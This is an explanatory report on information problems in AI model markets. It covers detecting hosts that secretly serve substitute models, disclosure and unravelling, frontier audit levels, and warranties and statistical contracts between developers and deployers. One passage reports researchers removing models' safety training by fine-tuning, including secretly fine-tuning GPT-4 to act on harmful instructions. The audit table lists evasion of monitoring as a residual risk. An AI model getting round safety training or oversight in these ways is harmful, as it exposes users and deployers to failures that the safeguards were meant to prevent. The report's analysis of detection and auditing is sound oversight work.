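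With secure hardware, customers would not have to guess which model a host is running. Some recent chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can prove to a customer which program and weights it is running. In a test with a small Llama model, using the sealed area reduced tokens per second by 3 per cent when 64 requests ran at once and by 15 per cent when one ran alone. A host would have to install the system and let customers verify it, and customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The proof also covers only the model's identity, so a careless update would pass if it was the one the host had promised.

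### Honest differences and false alarms

A host that uses an unusual temperature or penalises repeated words will fail a strict comparison even though it serves the right model. A test that allows for all such settings, however, may miss real swaps. In a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, Mei and colleagues present a test designed to avoid this problem. They reasoned that a legitimate setting shifts all of a service's answers together, while a partial swap adds a few answers that stand out from the rest.

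Their test scores each answer by how unlikely its words are under the advertised model:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

For each token in the answer, *s* is its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it), and *H* and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that point. The test then finds the single temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if it counts more than the advertised model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

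Mei and colleagues ran the test on 26 services from hosts they had reason to think were honest, using batches of 200 requests. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent, and all but three services stayed below 1 per cent. When they left the penalties for repeated words out of the list of legitimate settings, the developer's own Qwen service failed up to 27 per cent of the time. The host that adds its own system prompt failed between 79 and 99 per cent of the time, so the test can detect hidden instructions, though it can't distinguish them from a swap. The test almost never flagged heavily compressed models on short answers.

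They then simulated swaps by mixing real answers from other models into the advertised model's answers. The table shows how often the test caught a host that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but answered a tenth of requests with other models.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (sibling with a different design) | 73% | 100% |
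| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

When calibrated for the same range of honest settings, two earlier tests caught none of the 10 per cent swaps they faced. Mei and colleagues adapted those rival tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. In long answers, their own test almost never detected a model's previous release when it came from the developer's own platform. Such an outdated version may lack the latest safety fixes.

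A failed test is also weaker evidence of cheating than it may seem. Suppose one host in 20 cheats, and a test catches 70 per cent of the cheats but wrongly accuses 7 per cent of the honest hosts. Only about a third of the hosts that fail will be cheating. If a host fails a second, independent test, the probability that it is cheating rises to about 84 per cent. But an honest host with an unusual setting may keep failing, so the deployer should ask about settings before accusing anyone.

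### Whether the tests are good enough to deter cheating

A test can deter cheating without catching every swap, as long as it makes cheating unprofitable on average. In the running example, an honest supplier earns $20,000 a year at a fee of $420,000, which is worth $200,000 today if the contract continues for ever and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the deployer tests once a year and drops a supplier that fails, then by Shapiro's reasoning the test must catch a full swap, which saves $150,000 a year, at least 75 per cent of the time. If savings are proportional to the traffic swapped, a supplier that swaps a tenth of it saves only $15,000, so a 7.5 per cent chance of detection is enough. Most of the rates in the table are far higher than 7.5 per cent.

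False alarms do more damage. If the test wrongly fails an honest supplier 7 per cent of the time and the deployer acts on the first alarm, the future profits that the supplier protects by staying honest are worth only about $110,000. A full swap would then be profitable even if the test always detected it. The deployer can avoid this by repeating the test before acting. This costs little, since Mei and colleagues spent less than 16 US cents on requests and a few minutes of computing on each test.

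All of this helps a deployer that pays an outside host to run an open-weight model. With a closed model, the deployer has no copy of its own for comparison. Fingerprinting can use the developer's official service as the reference, as Zhang and colleagues did with the resellers. In a trial on six services they set up themselves, three of them dishonest, the method was right 96 per cent of the time, although each dishonest service used a substitute model for all its traffic. But if the developer is also the host, its official service is itself under suspicion. A deployer can then save the service's early answers and look for changes later, but a change alone won't show whether the service has become less safe.

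Hidden conduct is hardest to check for when a single company builds and runs the model. The evidence of actual cheating concerns anonymous resellers, which have little to lose. The case against large developers rests on their incentives, but a developer with thousands of customers would risk all of those contracts by cheating one customer to save money.

### What deployers do unseen

Developers have reason to worry about their customers' conduct too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews how companies that modify a model can make it more dangerous. The clearest example is fine-tuning, which is further training on the company's own data. Researchers have used fine-tuning to remove models' safety training at low cost while keeping most of their abilities. One team secretly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own API to act on harmful instructions.

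Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary, harmless training data had this effect. A hospital that retrains a model on its discharge letters may therefore make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests without the hospital or the developer knowing. The hospital could find out by testing the model again, but it has less reason to pay for testing if the developer gets the blame for failures.

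It is unclear how often such changes cause harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified examples, and suggest this is partly because it is hard to show that a particular modification caused a particular harm. Journalists also tend to describe the misuse without reporting whether anyone had modified the model. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, but it is also a reason not to use laboratory demonstrations to estimate how common the problem is.

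A deployer can supervise a model poorly without making any technical change. Suppose the deployer in the running example could pay a reviewer $30,000 a year to catch half of all serious failures before they did any damage. With the careless model, the reviewer would prevent $100,000 of losses, so a deployer that bears its own losses would hire one. If the developer had agreed to cover the losses, the deployer would be $30,000 better off without the reviewer. With the careful model, the reviewer would prevent only $10,000 of losses and wouldn't be worth the salary. So a deployer will also supervise too little if the developer has secretly substituted the careless model, because it thinks it has the careful one.

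A deployer may also use the model for something the licence doesn't cover. A company that licensed a model to answer customers' questions might let it approve refunds or advise people on their debts, where failures could be more frequent and more expensive than any the developer tested for. If the deployer uses the model through an API, the developer could in principle spot this in the requests, provided the contract allows it to read them. Running its own copy best protects the deployer from hidden conduct by the developer, but it also prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used.

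Moral hazard on both sides makes failures harder to interpret. Fifty serious failures in a year could come from an unreliable model whose output is reviewed well, or from a reliable model whose safeguards the deployer has weakened. A contract based only on the number of failures might penalise the wrong company. In 1979, Holmström analysed a similar problem in which a repairman maintains a machine that can also fail because of a part he doesn't control. If both sides can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more when the fault wasn't his, and keeping him diligent costs less. Doing the same for an AI licence would require a record of the model version, settings and instructions behind each failure, and each company usually holds only part of that record.

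## The view that developers can prove their safety through disclosure and audits

A careful developer loses business when deployers can't recognise its care, so it has good reason to show them evidence of it. In 1981, two economists argued separately that this motive can reveal every seller's quality, including that of bad sellers, without a law requiring disclosure. If the argument held for AI models, voluntary disclosure would largely solve the lemons problem.

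### How silence becomes bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a single seller with boxes of apples. Each box can hold up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many it contains. The seller may reveal as little as it likes but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this, so it states the true number.

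The same reasoning can apply to a whole market. Suppose four equally common models would cause 10, 40, 70 and 100 serious failures a year for the deployer in the running example. At $2,000 a failure, they are worth $480,000, $420,000, $360,000 and $300,000. If every developer kept quiet, the deployer would pay the average, $390,000. The developer of the best model would therefore publish its failure rate and charge $480,000. The average value of the other three models is $360,000, so the second developer publishes too and charges $420,000. That lowers the average to $330,000, so the third developer publishes and charges $360,000. Only the developer of the worst model stays silent, and the deployer knows that a silent developer's model would cause 100 failures a year. Economists call this process unravelling.

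Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but can't falsify it. His result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something. Grossman added that buyers must be able to verify a claim afterwards at negligible cost. An honest seller would then guarantee its claims, and buyers would treat any claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing.

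### Why the argument breaks down for AI models

A deployer would find it hard to check a developer's claim that its model fails once in 10,000 conversations, because the rate depends on what the conversations are about and some failures go unnoticed. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. Developers' claims are often closer to the doctor's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies tend to be vague about how well their safeguards work.

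Disclosure also costs money, and even a moderate cost can stop the unravelling halfway. Suppose it costs $40,000 per licence to prove a failure rate. The developers of the two best models would still pay. The third developer would stay silent, because it would keep $330,000 that way and only $320,000 after paying for proof. Deployers then couldn't tell its model from the worst one. If proof cost more than $90,000, nobody would disclose anything. Developers may also be deterred by what disclosure would reveal to competitors or criminals. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how their models might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, for fear of helping the wrong people.

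A deployer must also understand what the developer discloses. Grossman pointed out that a doctor could explain his contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient about four years of medical school. A hospital's procurement team may have the same trouble with a table of test results showing how well a model resists disguised harmful requests. If the team can't tell a good score from a bad one, a careful developer gains little by publishing its scores.

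Milgrom's second condition, that buyers can detect withholding, may be the hardest to meet. The seller of apples knows how many are in the box, but a developer may never have run the test that interests a deployer. Suppose half the developers in the four-model example haven't tested their models, and deployers can't tell which half. Out of eight developers, four have no results and the other four have one model of each grade. The two with the best results publish them. The other six stay silent: four have untested models, worth $390,000 on average, and two have bad results. Deployers will pay $370,000 for a model from this group, so both developers with bad results do better by withholding them. The developer of the worst model receives $70,000 more than it is worth. Requiring developers to publish all their results would prevent this, but it might also give some of them a reason not to test.

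### How much developers disclose

If deployers treated silence as bad news, developers would have disclosed nearly everything by now. But the average company scored 40 out of 100 in the latest transparency index, by Wan and colleagues. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks.

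The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and the 2025 result erased most of that gain. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian report on the index, advises caution about the drop because the 2025 edition added new criteria and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which newer ones have since replaced. In October 2026, Exame still described the 2025 edition, the third, as the current one.

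According to Stanford HAI, the pattern of scores shows that transparency depends on how much each company prioritises it and has little to do with industry-wide incentives. That counts against unravelling, which is an industry-wide incentive. However, the index also gives points for disclosures that a deployer worried about safety might not care about, such as a model's environmental impact, so a low score doesn't always mean that a company withheld something its customers wanted.

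A comparison by customer type fits the unravelling argument better. The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. On how they built their models, they scored around five times as many points on average as the nine companies that sell partly or wholly to consumers. Business customers may ask harder questions and reject suppliers that won't answer. But because the group has only four companies, IBM's near-perfect score raises its average substantially.

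### When a signal is credible

A signal can work even when the deployer can't check the claim behind it. Milgrom cites Michael Spence's 1973 account of higher education, in which talented workers get degrees to show employers their talent. Employers don't need to measure talent directly if only talented workers find the degree worth the trouble.

In the running example, suppose deployers will pay $480,000 for a certified model and $300,000 for an uncertified one. A careless developer would gain $180,000 by getting the certificate, so the certificate proves that a developer is careful only if it would cost a careless one more than that. A careful developer spends $400,000 to supply the model, so it can't afford to spend more than $80,000 on the certificate. If the deployer bargains the certified price down to $420,000, the certificate only has to cost a careless developer more than $120,000,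 but a careful one can spend no more than $20,000 on it.

System cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's tests and risks, don't obviously meet this condition. A careless developer can write one about as easily as a careful developer can. It would have more bad results to report, but it could omit them or describe them vaguely. A card becomes a credible signal when a developer is likely to be caught omitting results and would suffer for it. Outside testers could help expose omissions, but Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention such testers only in general terms, omit details of their methods or don't name them at all. If a card doesn't name its testers, a deployer can't ask them what it left out.

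A developer's admission of a safety problem in a model card is more believable than a reassurance, because the developer had a reason to leave it out. The admission can also help a deployer decide where to put its own checks, even if it doesn't show whether the developer is careful overall.

Another problem with published safety policies, in which a developer promises certain precautions as its models become more capable, is that the developer can usually rewrite them. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on the AI Safety Index, an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI. No company got more than a C+, and the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. A company might have a good reason to revise a promise, such as learning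 that a precaution is useless. But a careless developer risks little by making a promise it can withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive.

An audit is a better candidate because a careless developer can fail it.

### The case for frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the most advanced developers using confidential information, and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Part of their case is that audits could reduce adverse selection, which arises because careless developers can make similar safety claims to careful ones while spending less on safety. If audits make the difference visible, customers can reward careful developers, and governments and regulated industries can favour audited models when they buy. One audit could also serve thousands of deployers, most of which could not afford to examine a developer themselves. Tomei, Jain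 and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, add that an auditor can inspect material that would be risky to publish, which avoids some of the drawbacks that discourage open disclosure.

Many of those who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that assess AI companies, and so might gain from a bigger market for audits. They acknowledge, however, that audits always cost something, so if only some developers pay for them, the responsible ones may be at a disadvantage. Whether an audited developer gains or loses depends on whether deployers will pay enough extra to cover the cost.

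The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors verify more for themselves and accept less of what the company tells them.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on and off, plus some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
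| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
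| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware, tamper-evident logs and company sites, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers, which they define as those whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

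When the proposal appeared in January 2026, AAL-1 was the only level that matched existing audit practice. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and most assessments were one-off studies of a single model under confidential terms the developer had helped set. METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out one of the first reviews to reach AAL-1, which covered Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR saw an unredacted version of a safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

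The proposal forecast that AAL-2 would be possible by early to mid-2026 if companies first invested in ways to protect their secrets and agreed on standard methods. The obstacles to the upper levels are more technical. To rule out a hidden training run, for example, an auditor needs a reliable account of how the company used all its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues say is difficult to produce. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Staff were also scarce, with perhaps a few hundred people working full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI safety.

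A deployer should also read an audit's scope carefully. A developer may run many models, some with different safeguards for particular customers, so a good finding about the flagship model may not apply to the cheaper one that the deployer licenses. An audit report can go out of date within weeks if the developer relaxes a filter or changes the model's standing instructions. AAL-1 therefore deals mainly with the hidden type of one system at one time. Auditors begin to check for hidden action at AAL-2, where they verify that the model they examined is the one customers receive.

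### Whether an audit separates careful from careless

The price of an audit is no use as a signal if careful and careless developers pay the same amount. What separates them is the chance of failing. Suppose a careful developer always passes and a careless one passes with probability π. Let *F* be the audit fee per licence in thousands of dollars. A developer that fails loses the fee and has to sell at the uncertified price. The audit then keeps careless developers from applying, without driving careful ones away, if

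180π < *F* ≤ 80

A developer with a single licence couldn't afford an AAL-1 audit at these prices. If the audit cost $600,000 a year, a developer would need at least eight licences like the one in the running example to keep the fee under $80,000 per licence. With 1,000 licences, the fee would be only $600 per licence, which would matter little to a careful developer. But a careless developer of that size would also pay only $600 per licence for a chance at $180,000, so it would apply unless its chance of passing was below about one in 300. Audits therefore have to be more accurate for larger developers.

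An audit can reach that accuracy in theory. Suppose an auditor ran 10,000 test conversations and certified any model with four or fewer serious failures. A careful model would pass 99.6 per cent of the time and a careless one about 3 per cent. If the auditor allowed only two failures, a careless model would pass 0.3 per cent of the time, which is low enough to deter even the large developer, but a careful model would fail about 8 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the auditor recognises every serious failure.

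They also assume that the developer gets only one attempt. Under the four-failure rule, a careless developer that secretly hired ten auditors, each running its own tests, would have about a one-in-four chance of passing at least once. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

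An auditor that depends on a developer's fees may not want to fail it. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Unpaid evaluators depend on developers too, because a developer that dislikes their conclusions can refuse them access to its next model.

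Money for audits could also come from insurers, funds run by regulators, an industry-wide levy or deployers. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. At AAL-3, the proposal requires someone other than the developer to pay, but it doesn't recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence on which works best. It recommends that policymakers set up a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, to audit the auditors. The government would have to approve the body's standards, and the body could take away an auditor's accreditation.

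A lenient auditor can still be better than none. Suppose half of all developers are careful and would leave the market without audits. If an auditor passes every careful developer and 60 per cent of careless ones, about 62 per cent of certified developers will be careful, and the deployer would pay up to $412,500 for a certified model. If the audit costs $10,000 per licence, a careful developer would still make $2,500 and could stay. Spence's condition fails badly because most careless developers get the certificate, but the audit excludes enough of them to keep the market from collapsing. The deployer would still need to know how lenient the auditor was. If it assumed that every certified developer was careful and paid $480,000, it would lose money on average.

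### Visible compliance in place of real mitigation

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, by Burnat and Davidson (2026), makes the opposing case that developers will produce whatever evidence buyers demand and spend too little on actual safety. In their model, a developer chooses how open to be about its model, which covers documentation and access for auditors, and how much to spend on reducing harm. Deployers adopt any model whose openness reaches a fixed minimum. Once the deployer has adopted the model, the developer's payoff is

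*B* − cost of openness − cost of mitigation − λ*F* × *q*(*p* + Δ)

*B* is what the developer earns from the deal, and *q* is the probability of harm, which falls with mitigation. λ*F* is the scale of the penalties (this *F* is not the audit fee). *p* is the chance that someone obtains usable evidence of the harm from the developer's documents or the deployer's own monitoring, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits that the developer can't control.

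In this theoretical model, openness beyond the minimum costs the developer money and makes penalties more likely without winning more business, so the developer stops at the minimum. It then reduces harm only as far as the threat of penalties makes this worthwhile. That threat weakens as the deployer builds its software and procedures around the developer's AI, because switching to a competitor becomes expensive. The deployer then gains less from finding a problem, so it monitors less closely.

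In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm without any mitigation is 60 per cent, and the best level of mitigation for society would eliminate it. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the developer reduces it only to 37 per cent. Lower switching costs reduce it to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. By the same formula, audits of that strength would eliminate the harm even if switching costs stayed high. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates for any real market.

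The model assumes part of its conclusion, because its deployers accept or reject a product at a fixed threshold and never pay more for better evidence. If a deployer in the running example would pay $180,000 more for a demanding certificate, a careful developer would have a reason to go well beyond the minimum. The model's accuracy therefore depends on how deployers buy. If a procurement department only checks whether a system card exists, the developer will probably provide little other evidence of safety.

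Burnat and Davidson disagree with Brundage and colleagues less than it first seems. Their criticism applies to documents and to audits whose scope, data and publication the developer controls, which describes much of the practice up to AAL-1. Burnat and Davidson favour independent audit rights, and Brundage and colleagues also warn against audits that become a box-ticking exercise.

### What the law requires

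The European Union's AI Act gives some deployers a right to information. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

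Under the EU AI Act, a developer's documentation must give the deployer a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its size and design, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include safety test results or known failures. Developers of the most powerful models must record their evaluation results for regulators, but not for deployers. A deployer could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without such results, though Article 53 also protects the developer's trade secrets. Most open-weight models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this documentation duty.

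A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories agree to answer deployers' requests for further information needed to understand the model, normally within 14 days. As Brundage and colleagues explain, the code also requires independent outside evaluations if the developer can find qualified evaluators, which may be difficult while there are so few. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues' proposal appeared. Exame reports that companies that signed tend to score slightly higher on the transparency index, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

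California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. That comes close to the ban on lying in Grossman's market. But the law defines a catastrophe as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The losses from a customer-service model that causes 100 failures a year at $2,000 each fall far below this threshold. SB 53 also doesn't require any audits.

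California legislators introduced two bills on audits in February 2025, and neither had become law by the end of that year. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. Such a defence would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also make certification more attractive to careless developers and give certified developers less reason to stay careful between audits.

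## The view that contracts should make the developer pay for failures

A deployer wouldn't need to know how safe a model was if the developer paid for every failure. A careless developer would then bear the cost even if nobody could observe its carelessness. A contract can arrange this through a warranty or an indemnity. A warranty is a promise about the product, with a remedy if the promise proves false. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually when a third party sues. Developers already offer some of both, but their standard terms give deployers very little protection against safety failures.

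### What standard licences cover

In 2023, some argued that the EU's planned AI Act need only regulate the companies at the end of the supply chain, because those companies would refuse to buy models unless developers provided guarantees. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) checked this argument against the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five sold their models "as is", disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damage. At least four also capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Anthropic's terms were the most one-sided, because business customers had to cover the company against almost any claim arising from their access to its models, even if the customers had broken no rule.

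Developers have since accepted one risk, copyright claims. *Anthropic Indemnification*, by Durner, quotes an announcement in which Anthropic promised to defend API customers against these claims from January 2024. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company now defends paying customers against any claim that their authorised use of its models, or the output, violates someone's intellectual property, and pays the resulting judgments. It provides everything else "as is", and customers must decide whether the output suits their purpose and when a person should review it. Outside the indemnity, Anthropic's liability excludes lost profits and is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Customers now have to cover Anthropic only for claims about the data they supply and breaches of its usage rules.

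OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a similar indemnity for its API, but a customer loses it by switching off or ignoring the relevant safety features, or by modifying the output. Test versions of products carry no indemnity, and customers are responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf. In its general agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. This warranty would help a deployer worried about safety only if the documentation stated a failure rate. The same agreement required customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims about the applications they built with its models.

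ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records a newer version of the agreement that took effect in January 2026. According to its *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*, OpenAI still excludes such damages, as do 292 of the 352 platforms on the site. Because the exclusion is so common, a deployer can't infer much from it about how safe a developer's models are.

Neither company's standard terms promise compensation for unsafe behaviour. A large customer may negotiate better terms in private, but the Future of Life Institute doubted that small companies had the bargaining power to do so. Bridge, Costales and colleagues, several of whom work for large buyers such as Caterpillar and Capital One, offer model clauses for customers in *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*. Even they list a performance and accuracy warranty under "Possible Future Issues". Their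 service-level template does have places for a hallucination rate (how often the model invents facts) and customer credits, and a rate of serious failures could be added.

Copyright is an easier risk for a developer to accept because the developer chose the training data, a court decides whether anyone infringed a right, and the exclusions leave customers responsible for their own misconduct. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, suggest that Microsoft's 2023 copyright pledge could also commit the company to invest more in avoiding infringement, since it would pay for any that occurred. A safety warranty could commit a developer to invest more in preventing failures for the same reason.

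### A full warranty

In the running example, each serious failure costs the deployer $2,000. Suppose the developer agrees to reimburse the deployer for each one and charges $500,000 a year, which is what the service would be worth if nothing went wrong.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of supply | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Compensation for failures | $20,000 | $200,000 |
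| Profit | $80,000 | $50,000 |

The deployer breaks even with either developer, so it does not need to know which one it has hired. Each developer's profit now equals the whole value its model creates, and the careful one earns more.

Competition would improve the deal for the deployer. A careful developer can cut its fee to $420,000 without losing money, but a careless one can cut only to $450,000. At $440,000, the deployer gains $60,000 and a careful developer earns $20,000, while a careless one would lose $10,000, so careless developers stay away. Without the warranty, they could instead drive careful developers out. The warranty also deters hidden action, because a developer that secretly switched to the careless model would save $150,000 but pay $180,000 more in compensation.

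This works even if the developer repays only part of the loss. The careless model causes 90 more failures a year, so any payment above about $1,667 per failure makes the switch unprofitable. The deployer could bear the remaining $333.

Warranties probably have costs that deter even careful developers. Grossman's reasoning implies that if warranties were as effective as this view holds, any developer that refused to give one would have a bad model. But deployers buy from developers that sell "as is", and it is unlikely that all of these developers are careless.

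### The deployer's own care

A developer that pays for every failure also insures the deployer against the deployer's own mistakes. Suppose the deployer has to keep updating the refund rules that the model consults. The work costs $15,000 a year, and neglecting it would cause 20 extra failures and $40,000 of damage, whichever model is running. A deployer that bears its own losses will do the work. If the developer pays for those losses, the deployer won't, and the developer will have to raise its fee by $40,000 to cover the claims. Together the two companies lose $25,000 a year, which is the $40,000 of damage minus the $15,000 saved on the work.

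Splitting the loss doesn't solve this. The deployer will keep the rules up to date only if it bears at least $750 of each failure, and the developer will stay careful only if it bears at least $1,667. Together, those shares exceed the $2,000 loss. The contract could make the developer pay $1,667 and give the deployer only $1,250, with the remaining $417 going to charity, but the two companies would then do better to settle each failure privately.

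Exclusions are more practical. The developer could refuse to pay for failures caused by outdated rules, as OpenAI's indemnity excludes customers who switch off safety features. Each company would then pay for the failures it could prevent. But someone has to establish the cause of each failure, and every exclusion gives the developer another ground for contesting a claim.

### Paying for a test result

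The two companies can avoid arguing about individual failures if the fee depends on a test that both accept in advance. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) calculates how large such a fee must be. It addresses suppliers that charge by the token and secretly answer with a cheaper model. In its scheme, the customer announces a payment for each possible test score, the supplier chooses a model, and an automated evaluator scores the answers.

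With a pass-or-fail test, the rule is simple. Let *p*H and *p*L be the chances that the expensive and the cheap model pass, and *c*H and *c*L what they cost the supplier. A bonus *t* for passing makes the expensive model the better choice if

*t*(*p*H − *p*L) ≥ *c*H − *c*L

Suppose the deployer in the running example tests the model on 1,000 conversations and fails it for a single serious failure. The careful model passes with probability 0.905 and the careless one with probability 0.368. Care costs the developer an extra $150,000 and raises the chance of passing by 0.537, so the bonus for passing must be at least $150,000 ÷ 0.537, or about $279,000. With a basic fee of $147,000 on top, a careful developer receives $400,000 on average and a careless one $250,000. Each amount just covers the developer's costs, so a slightly larger bonus makes care more profitable.

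The deployer pays no more on average than it would if it could see which model it had. But the developer takes on a good deal of risk, because in nearly one year in ten the careful model fails through bad luck and its developer loses more than $250,000. A better test reduces this risk. The careful model almost always passes the 10,000-conversation test from the discussion of audits, which allows four failures, and the bonus falls to about $155,000.

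Saig and colleagues proved a general version of this for a customer that faces several possible cheap models and doesn't know what any of them costs. It knows only an upper limit, *b*, on the difference in cost between the model it wants and the cheapest. A test can make two kinds of error. FP is the chance that a cheap model passes, FN is the chance that the wanted model fails, and TP, which equals 1 − FN, is the chance that the wanted model passes. If the customer uses the test that does best against whichever cheap model is hardest to tell apart, then

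smallest possible maximum payment = *b* / (1 − (FP + FN))

smallest possible average payment = *b* / (1 − FP/TP)

When there are more than two scores, the best test under the first formula minimises the sum of the errors, while the best test under the second minimises the ratio. For the 1,000-conversation test, the first formula gives a bonus of $279,000, and the second gives the bonus's average cost when the supplier is careful, about $253,000. The theorem reduces the problem of designing a contract to that of designing a good statistical test. It also gives the price of using a bad test, since the payment grows without limit as the test's errors approach those of a coin toss.

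They tested the method on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 models and their programming versions, using estimated electricity costs. The required payment depended on the gap between the models' pass rates. The contract cost more for an easy set of programming problems than for a hard set, because the small models did nearly as well as the large one on the easy problems. Allowing for the customer's ignorance of costs added about 15 per cent to the payment on both sets.

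For open-ended conversations, GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Among contracts that never paid less for a better score, the one with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic rate for most of the rest and extra for the best. It cost $5.48 per million tokens on average and never more than $6.63. A contract designed for the lowest average cost paid only for the best answers. It averaged $4.82 but could pay up to $12.20, and Saig and colleagues warn that it might put off risk-averse suppliers. These contracts were based on 80 prompts and much older models, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact prices.

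Their contracts never let the customer fine the supplier, so they are poorly suited to rare failures. If the deployer in the running example paid a bonus for each good conversation, the pass rates would be 99.99 and 99.9 per cent. The cost gap is $1.50 per conversation, so each bonus would have to be about $1,667, or $167 million a year in total. A warranty creates the same incentive by having the developer pay the deployer $1,667 for each of the few conversations that go wrong. Grouping conversations into one large test reduces the bonus to a realistic size, but only if failures are common enough for the test to find them.

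### Paying for an expert inspection

An automated score may miss what an expert would notice. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies contracts in which the customer sees a cheap signal first and can then pay for a second opinion. For example, a customer can check for free that AI-written code compiles, then decide whether to hire a programmer to inspect it. The contract states which signals will trigger an inspection and what the supplier earns after each result. Finding the best contract is computationally hard in general, but feasible when the supplier has only a few models to choose from, as an AI host often does.

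Inspection can cost more than it is worth. Garbuz and colleagues give a case in which an honest deal would create value, but the inspection needed to keep the supplier honest uses up all of that value. In the running example, the careful model creates only $30,000 a year more than the careless one, so a deployer that could otherwise buy the careless model for what it is worth shouldn't spend more than $30,000 a year on inspections.

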